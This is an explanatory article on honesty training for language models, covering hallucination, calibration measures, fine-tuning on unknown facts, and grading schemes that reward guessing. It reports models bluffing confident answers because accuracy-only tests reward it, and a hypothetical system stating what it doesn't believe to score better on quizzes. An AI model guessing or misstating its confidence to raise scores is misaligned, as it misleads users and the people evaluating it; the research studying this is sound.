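# Honesty training for language models: self-knowledge, calibration and retrieval

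## What does honesty require of a language model besides correct answers?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask factual questions of chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbots answer in the same fluent, confident prose whether the answer is true or false. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Honesty training aims to get models to report what they take to be true and how sure they are of it. It includes training in abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when the model lacks the knowledge.

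### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Because −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, confident mistakes raise the average most. At the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pretrained the models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books.

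Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why a model will produce some false statements even if its training text has no errors. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but birthdays don't follow one. Einstein's birthday appears in the text many times, but a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. A model that has learned what birthday sentences look like will still produce a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a freshly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

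Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Post-training turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, and most honesty training happens at this stage.

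A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its trained parameters without looking anything up. With retrieval, a search tool fetches documents and puts them into the model's input. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an outsider cannot verify whether a model has a given fact, since the fact may be absent or may be stored but out of reach. They instead test whether the model can produce the fact by rephrasing the question and varying the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. They count the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the right answer. People fail in a similar way when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. One right answer is enough to show that the knowledge is accessible, but even thirty wrong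 answers don't show that it is inaccessible, because another phrasing might have worked.

### One question, four answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One of the questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Here are four possible replies, judged by three standards. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements about the world. Honesty means reporting what one takes to be true, including how sure one is.

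| Reply | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst." | Right | Nothing false | Honest if the model is as sure as it sounds; a lucky guess in the same flat tone is not |
| "Virgil van Dijk." | Wrong | False | Honest if the model is sure and mistaken; a bluff if it is guessing |
| "Perhaps Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not sure." | Wrong | Wrong name, marked as doubtful | Honest if the doubt is real |
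| "I don't know." | No credit | Nothing false | Honest if the answer is lacking; an evasion if it is not |

A plain accuracy score gives the first reply one point and the other three nothing, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Wei and colleagues instead grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This separates "I don't know" from an error, but it still gives the bluff and the hedged guess the same grade, because any reply that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect, even if it is hedged.

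Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because "I'm not sure" gives the reader a cue to check and a flat assertion does not. Researchers have not settled on this definition. In Kim and colleagues' audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things. Automatic grading adds noise to the rates because it can mark a valid answer wrong when the list of accepted answers omits it, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions.

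Every entry in the honesty column contains an "if" because honesty depends on what information the model had, which can't be determined from the reply alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) states that a model can be frequently correct but dishonest, or occasionally wrong but honest, and that accuracy tests cannot detect the difference even in principle.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

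Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out the distinction formally. For any statement *S*:

- a system is truthful if states(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*);
- a system is honest if states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*);
- a system is undeluded if believes(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*).

An honest system says only what it believes, so if all its beliefs are true, everything it says is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system that believes the Earth is flat can honestly say so. A system can also be dishonest while saying something true. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes.

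Evans and colleagues would rather have regulators and developers aim at truthfulness than at honesty, partly because truthfulness is easier to check. An evaluator can check a statement against the world, but it is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, and a developer could escape an honesty check by building a system too opaque to read. They also argue that aiming at honesty can create a perverse incentive. If training rewards a certain falsehood and also penalises the system for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Since perfect truthfulness is out of reach, their working standard is that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised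 as such.

This is a sensible choice for a regulator, but it is incomplete. A system that never says anything is perfectly truthful and honest by these definitions, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, so either standard must be paired with a requirement to give useful answers. They also describe a broader truthfulness, which would require a system to be well calibrated, self-aware and open about the limits of its knowledge, but they set it aside as too vague to write rules around. A model needs these qualities to abstain at the right moments. Even the narrow standard partly requires them, because a system can hardly avoid statements that are likely to be false without some estimate of that likelihood.

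### The definition that Anthropic's researchers proposed

Writing in the same year, Askell and colleagues instead wanted a short description of a well-behaved assistant, and settled on "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their four bullet points on honesty set a demanding standard.

The assistant should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. It should also be honest about its capabilities and knowledge and, ideally, about its internal state, so far as it has access to that. Degrees of confidence cover a case that the formal definition above leaves out. A model that puts the chance that Weghorst scored at 60% neither plainly believes nor plainly disbelieves that he did, so to be honest, it should convey the 60%.

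Askell and colleagues want an assistant to be honest about its own knowledge, and they warn that it is not enough to imitate the replies one would expect from a seemingly humble and honest expert. This rules out the easiest approach, since imitation is what pretraining teaches. A model that copies a modest historian will express doubt only where historians do, but its own knowledge has different gaps. It may lack a date that any specialist knows by heart, and imitating the specialist would then mean giving a confident answer that the model can only make up. Imitation can also lead to false claims about abilities. Askell and colleagues mention an assistant that implies it can book a flight because the people in its training text could, and they call the result an "honest-seeming facade".

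*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, states explicitly that honesty requires a system to recognise what it does and does not know. This is self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The paper uses "honesty" more loosely, as an umbrella term that also covers truthfulness and calibration. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) still cites the 2021 definition for the idea that a model should say "I don't know" about questions beyond its knowledge, and divides honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression. A model that answers a question without knowing the answer may have no signal that it lacks the answer, or it may have the signal and fail to put it into words. The division is useful because training that fixes the second problem will not fix the first.

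Askell and colleagues also expected that developers could train more of honesty without human input than the other two criteria, because honesty is more objective. Their two examples were calibration training on factual claims and the use of search to make answers more accurate. Calibration training changes how a model reports the knowledge it has, while search supplies information it may not have. Developers later built whole systems around search, but Askell and colleagues listed it with calibration as a way to make models more honest.

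### Measuring calibration, and what it misses

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The confidence can be a probability computed from the model's output or a percentage the model states in words. Weather forecasting supplies the standard picture: over all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

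$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can establish this for every *p*, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th bin, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in it. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is their average confidence. If a model reports 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

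*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the choice of bins affects the ECE. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence on fifty questions and gets 45 right, then gives 88% on another fifty and gets 40 right. It is more confident on the set where it is less accurate. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero, while two narrower bins, one for each set, give 0.08. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

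Now take a model that says 60% every time and gets 60 of 100 right. Its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for finding the 40 wrong answers, because every answer carries the same number. The missing quality is discrimination: giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the level. Its measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

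$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences and ignores calibration entirely. The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared distance between each confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *c<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

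$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. Four imaginary models, each with 60 right answers out of 100, show how the measures can give different results.

| Confidence on 100 questions | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all (60 right) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all (60 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
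| 90% on fifty (45 right), 30% on fifty (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on fifty (45 right), 95% on fifty (15 right) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The model in the bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, but its confidence carries as much information as that of the model above it. Relabelling every 99% as 90% and every 95% as 30% would make the two identical. No such relabelling can help the model whose confidence is always 60%, because that figure matches its average accuracy but doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

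Kadavath and colleagues argue that if a model is calibrated when asked whether it can answer a given question, it must have some knowledge of what it knows. That is right, but this self-knowledge may be limited to its overall accuracy. Useful abstention also requires confidence that is higher on questions the model would get right. If the model in the third row abstains when its confidence is below 50%, it answers 50 questions with 5 errors instead of 100 with 40. It also declines 15 questions it would have got right, which is over-abstention. At the same threshold, the model that always reports 60% confidence answers all 100 questions, including those it gets wrong. At a 70% threshold, it answers none.

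## Why must honesty training take account of what the model knows?

Example answers alone are a poor way to teach a model when to abstain. The people who write these answers for supervised fine-tuning usually don't know which facts the model learned in pretraining, so they can teach it to make things up even if every answer they write is true.

### The right example answer differs from model to model

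One SimpleQA question is about which Dutch player scored against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A careful writer looks it up and gives "Wout Weghorst" as the example answer. If the model learned about the goal in pretraining, the example teaches it to report a fact it knows. If it didn't, nothing in its parameters connects the question with that name, but training still pushes it to produce the name. Over thousands of such examples, the adjustment that helps with all of them is to give a plausible name in a confident tone. The model therefore learns to assert things it doesn't know, even though every example is correct.

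If a cautious writer supplies "I don't know" as the training answer, a model that lacks the fact learns the right lesson, but a model that has the fact learns to withhold it.

| | Example answer: "Wout Weghorst" | Example answer: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Learns to report what it knows | Learns to withhold what it knows |
| Model lacks the fact | Learns to assert without knowledge | Learns to admit ignorance |

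A writer can't choose the right column without knowing the row, and the row can change with every new model.

Researchers call this kind of imitation behaviour cloning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trace the worry to several people, including Leo Gao, who wrote a post about it in 2021, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who lectured on it at Berkeley in 2023.

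Gao's argument covers any imitator that has less information than the person it copies. Let *h* be the information that only the person has, and let *x* be the answer. The best the model can do is to average over everything *h* might be:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

When the model draws an answer from this distribution, it in effect guesses *h* and then speaks as if it had observed it. Someone who watched the match would name the scorer without hedging, so the model imitates this by picking a scorer and stating the name as fact. Conversely, a model that imitates someone who knows less than it does will express doubts it has no reason to have.

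The Decoder, an AI news site, reported Schulman's example of a fine-tuning question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the answer, "Solo", was missing from the pretraining text, the example teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman expected the same problem when one model writes the examples for another. He predicted that small models like Alpaca, which learned to follow instructions from the output of a larger OpenAI model, would hallucinate more because they imitate answers that rest on knowledge they don't have.

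### Why Schulman looked to reinforcement learning

Example answers can show a model how to express doubt, dispute a false premise or admit a mistake. Schulman argued that they can't teach it when to do so, because that depends on what the model knows. In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on whether the model's own answer is right. A confident answer then earns a reward when the model knows the fact and usually a penalty when it doesn't. The model learns to answer when it knows the fact and abstain when it doesn't, without anyone having to list what it knows.

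This works only if something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Schulman thought there was such a difference, at least for simple questions, where models seemed able to estimate whether they knew the answer.

Schulman was less sure about long answers. A long reply usually mixes true and false claims, and a hundred lines of code may contain only one wrong line. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two replies a person would prefer, but it did not reliably measure how much better or more accurate that reply was. The people who supplied the preferences could not check every claim, so the training rewarded, in his words, "what's convincing, what sounds right". Trainers who use reinforcement learning don't have to know in advance what the model knows, but they do need a grader that can tell true claims from false ones.

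### What happens when a model learns facts it lacked

Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. They used questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's single most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 per question.

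A question counted as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. It was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets of examples (24%), and "maybe known" if that answer was right with only some of them (23%). The remaining 17% were "weakly known", meaning that the most probable answer was wrong with every set but at least one randomly sampled answer was right.

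They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size, each with a different share of unknown questions. They tested the copies on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so each copy had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Unless its fine-tuning examples included "I don't know", a copy always gave an answer, so a lower test score meant more false statements.

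The models learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best score on a separate set of development questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the models had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the models could reproduce every example, and the unknown ones did real damage. A simple equation summarised the pattern:

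$$\text{Accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the fine-tuning set, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On test questions about types of fact that the fine-tuning set didn't cover, the coefficients had the same signs but were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0). So learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make a model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

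The damage was greatest for a model fine-tuned only on unknown questions. Its accuracy on highly known test questions, which it had reliably answered before, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Two explanations fit that fall. The model may have picked up a habit of guessing, as the behaviour-cloning argument predicts, or storing new facts may have overwritten old ones. Gekhman and colleagues favour the first explanation. The fall's spread to unrelated types of fact supports it, although overwriting could also spread. A later paper on the same effect, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), includes a "forgetting law", so guessing may not be the whole explanation.

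Fine-tuning only on the facts that a model knows best turned out not to be ideal. A model fine-tuned on maybe-known questions reached 43.6% accuracy at the early stopping point, compared with 40.5% for one fine-tuned on highly known questions, because it was much better at recalling facts that it knew less well. The useful examples were near the edge of the model's knowledge, and a developer has to measure that knowledge to find them.

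Gekhman and colleagues also tried the other remedy. They took a set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Answers to the unknown half | Length of training | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
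| True answers | Early stop | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

With the new labels, errors fell by more than half, and longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. The model also gave fewer correct answers overall, so part of the improvement came from declining questions it could have answered correctly.

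The study tested one model on questions with answers of a few words. Gekhman and colleagues say it was hard to repeat the work on other models because sorting the questions alone took more than 15 million runs of the model. They also cite similar results from other researchers' experiments, and report that Meta took care to match fine-tuning examples to pretraining knowledge when it built its Llama 3 models.

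### Where a model's made-up answers come from

A wrong answer can take many forms, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what determines the form. Their hypothesis was that a model can't fit unfamiliar examples one by one, at least not easily, but can still reduce its training loss by learning the kind of answer that such examples usually have. The best response of this kind ignores the question:

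$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr)$$

Here *y* is a response, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the training signal for example *i* and *L* is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is the mix of answers among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues called this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a model would default to it for any new question beyond its knowledge.

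They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions from an exam called MMLU. They compared two versions of the fine-tuning data that differed only in the unfamiliar examples. In one, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards equal odds on all four letters, while the other moved towards half B and half C.

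In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The first version gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and that model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was a control that is directly relevant to the behaviour-cloning argument. It contained just as many "I don't know" answers but attached them to questions at random, and the model trained on it abstained regardless of whether a question was familiar. To teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, the "I don't know" answers therefore had to be attached to questions that this particular model could not answer.

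They also tested Schulman's suggestion on a small scale. Both reward schemes gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, since a guess could not score lower and might score higher. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained, and nobody had to label which questions it knew. Under that second scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance *p* of being right satisfies 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.6.

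Reward models can hallucinate in the same way. If a reward model's unfamiliar training examples all contain correct answers, it learns to rate any answer on an unfamiliar subject as correct. Reinforcement learning will then reward made-up claims on those subjects. Kang and colleagues found that overrating did more harm than underrating. When they trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar material, the language models trained with those reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries. This partly supports Schulman's concern about who grades long answers.

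These experiments don't show what the model detects when it treats a question as unfamiliar. It may detect that it lacks the particular fact, or only that the question looks obscure.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Fine-tuning can't be the only cause of hallucination, because models make up facts before any fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues explain why in their 2025 paper. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

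Their proof links writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now build a sorting test in which half the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. Write err for the share of errors in what the model generates and err<sub>iiv</sub> for its error rate on the sorting test, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then

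$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 comes from the weight of false statements in the sorting test. Each has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|), but the model wrongly accepts one only if it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the weight. A model can also wrongly reject true statements because it gives them too little probability. The missing probability goes to other statements, and most of it goes to false ones when they far outnumber true ones.

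The term *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small *δ* calibrated, which is a narrower idea than calibrated confidence in answers. They show that pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because when the gap is large, rescaling the model's probabilities alone could reduce its loss.

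If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no information about it and gives each of the 365 possible dates, 364 of them wrong, a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the sorting test wrong, and *δ* is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula then gives an error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

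A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* in this example would be 1, because it would put all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that stay close to the statistics of their training text. For example, a system that answers only what it can find in a database or work out with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates.

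### Why facts seen only once matter

The 20% rule for birthdays uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many facts are missing from it. This kind of estimate goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample have turned up only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next item will be new. So if someone asks for birthdays in the same proportions as they occur in the text, about a fifth of the questions will be about people the model has not seen, where it can only guess or abstain. The errors don't necessarily fall on the birthdays that appear once, because the model has seen those and may remember them.

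For facts of this kind, which follow no pattern, the exact bound is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person, an sr of 0.20 and a *δ* of zero, the bound comes to about 18%. With a million examples, it drops to about 8%, so the simple 20% rule holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely bear out the link between hallucination and facts seen once.

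The rule doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model is poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model that processes text in larger pieces is also poorly suited to counting the letters in a word.

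### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, an answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. For example, someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while someone who abstains has none.

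"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a 10-point scale, and its instructions could place "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release, so models tend to keep guessing when it raises their scores.

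That last step is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result, since Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading schemes. Kang and colleagues ran a small experiment close to this. Their model guessed when abstaining was penalized as much as an error, and abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

### Deriving the confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target *t* and tell the model how it will grade the answer: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

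$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence, if accurate, exceeds the stated target.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; the 2026 version has 3.)

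| Target *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 | Expected score at *p* = 0.8 | Expected score at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row shows ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A test could also give 0 points for errors and *t* points for abstaining, which produces the same threshold.

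Penalising errors is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric, and that the main tests should adopt it rather than only a few specialised ones. A model that is unsure can then guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high. The same scoring rule can serve as a reward in training.

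The rule gives a model a reason to use its estimate of *p*, but it doesn't supply the estimate, and it can't help a model that is equally confident of everything.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how much an accuracy score can leave out. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

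| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.01 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty for wrong answers reverses their ranking. But even the newer model scores below zero at a penalty of 1, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

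The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the table can't show whether the newer one abstained on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues came closer to testing this for the 2026 paper, when they ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong and abstained on only 1.5%. o4-mini got fewer right under the same instruction, 20.2%.

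When GPT-5-mini had to answer, it attempted about an additional 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only about 6 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was therefore right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave when it could abstain. This is an estimate because the two runs are separate, but it suggests that the model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It had some ability to tell which questions it could answer, but under plain accuracy grading, using that ability lowered its score.

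### Would better grading be enough?

A company that sells a chatbot has a reason to resist this, because people come to it for answers and may leave for a rival that always gives one. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. Kalai and colleagues reply that the right balance depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and a stated confidence threshold lets one model serve both cases. This works well in a test, but they concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so in ordinary use the developer must still choose one under commercial pressure.

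Another concern is that a model may need extra computation to find out how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues respond that knowing one's limits can take far less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when it gets a question in Māori. But they add that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, and such partial knowledge is the usual case. Their point about computation concerns calibration, but useful abstention also requires discrimination, the ability to tell likely correct answers from likely errors.

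The 2026 paper's main experiment illustrates the drawback and also tests whether changing the grading is enough. It added a simple check to four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the model abstained. This takes three runs of the model instead of one. The table gives each model's average score without and with the check.

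| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Score at penalty 1, plain question | Score at penalty 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but improved every score that penalized errors. A developer who measures only accuracy would reject a method that makes the model more reliable, as the incentive argument predicts.

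Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated how errors and abstentions would be scored. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

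## How well does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Pretrained models have good estimates on many kinds of questions, although nobody trains them for this. Whether a chatbot's estimates are as good depends on its post-training, the task and how researchers measure its confidence.

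### Lettered multiple-choice questions

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and took the probability the model gave to each letter as its confidence in that option.

The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, on MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples. Calibration was not correlated with accuracy across BIG Bench tasks, and the largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a logic test that was hard for language models at the time.

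Calibration depended heavily on the answer format. It was worse when the models had to write the options out in full than when they answered with a letter. If a model has to write out the name of the first US president, the probability of that answer is divided among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of naming him. A letter is a single token that stands for the whole option.

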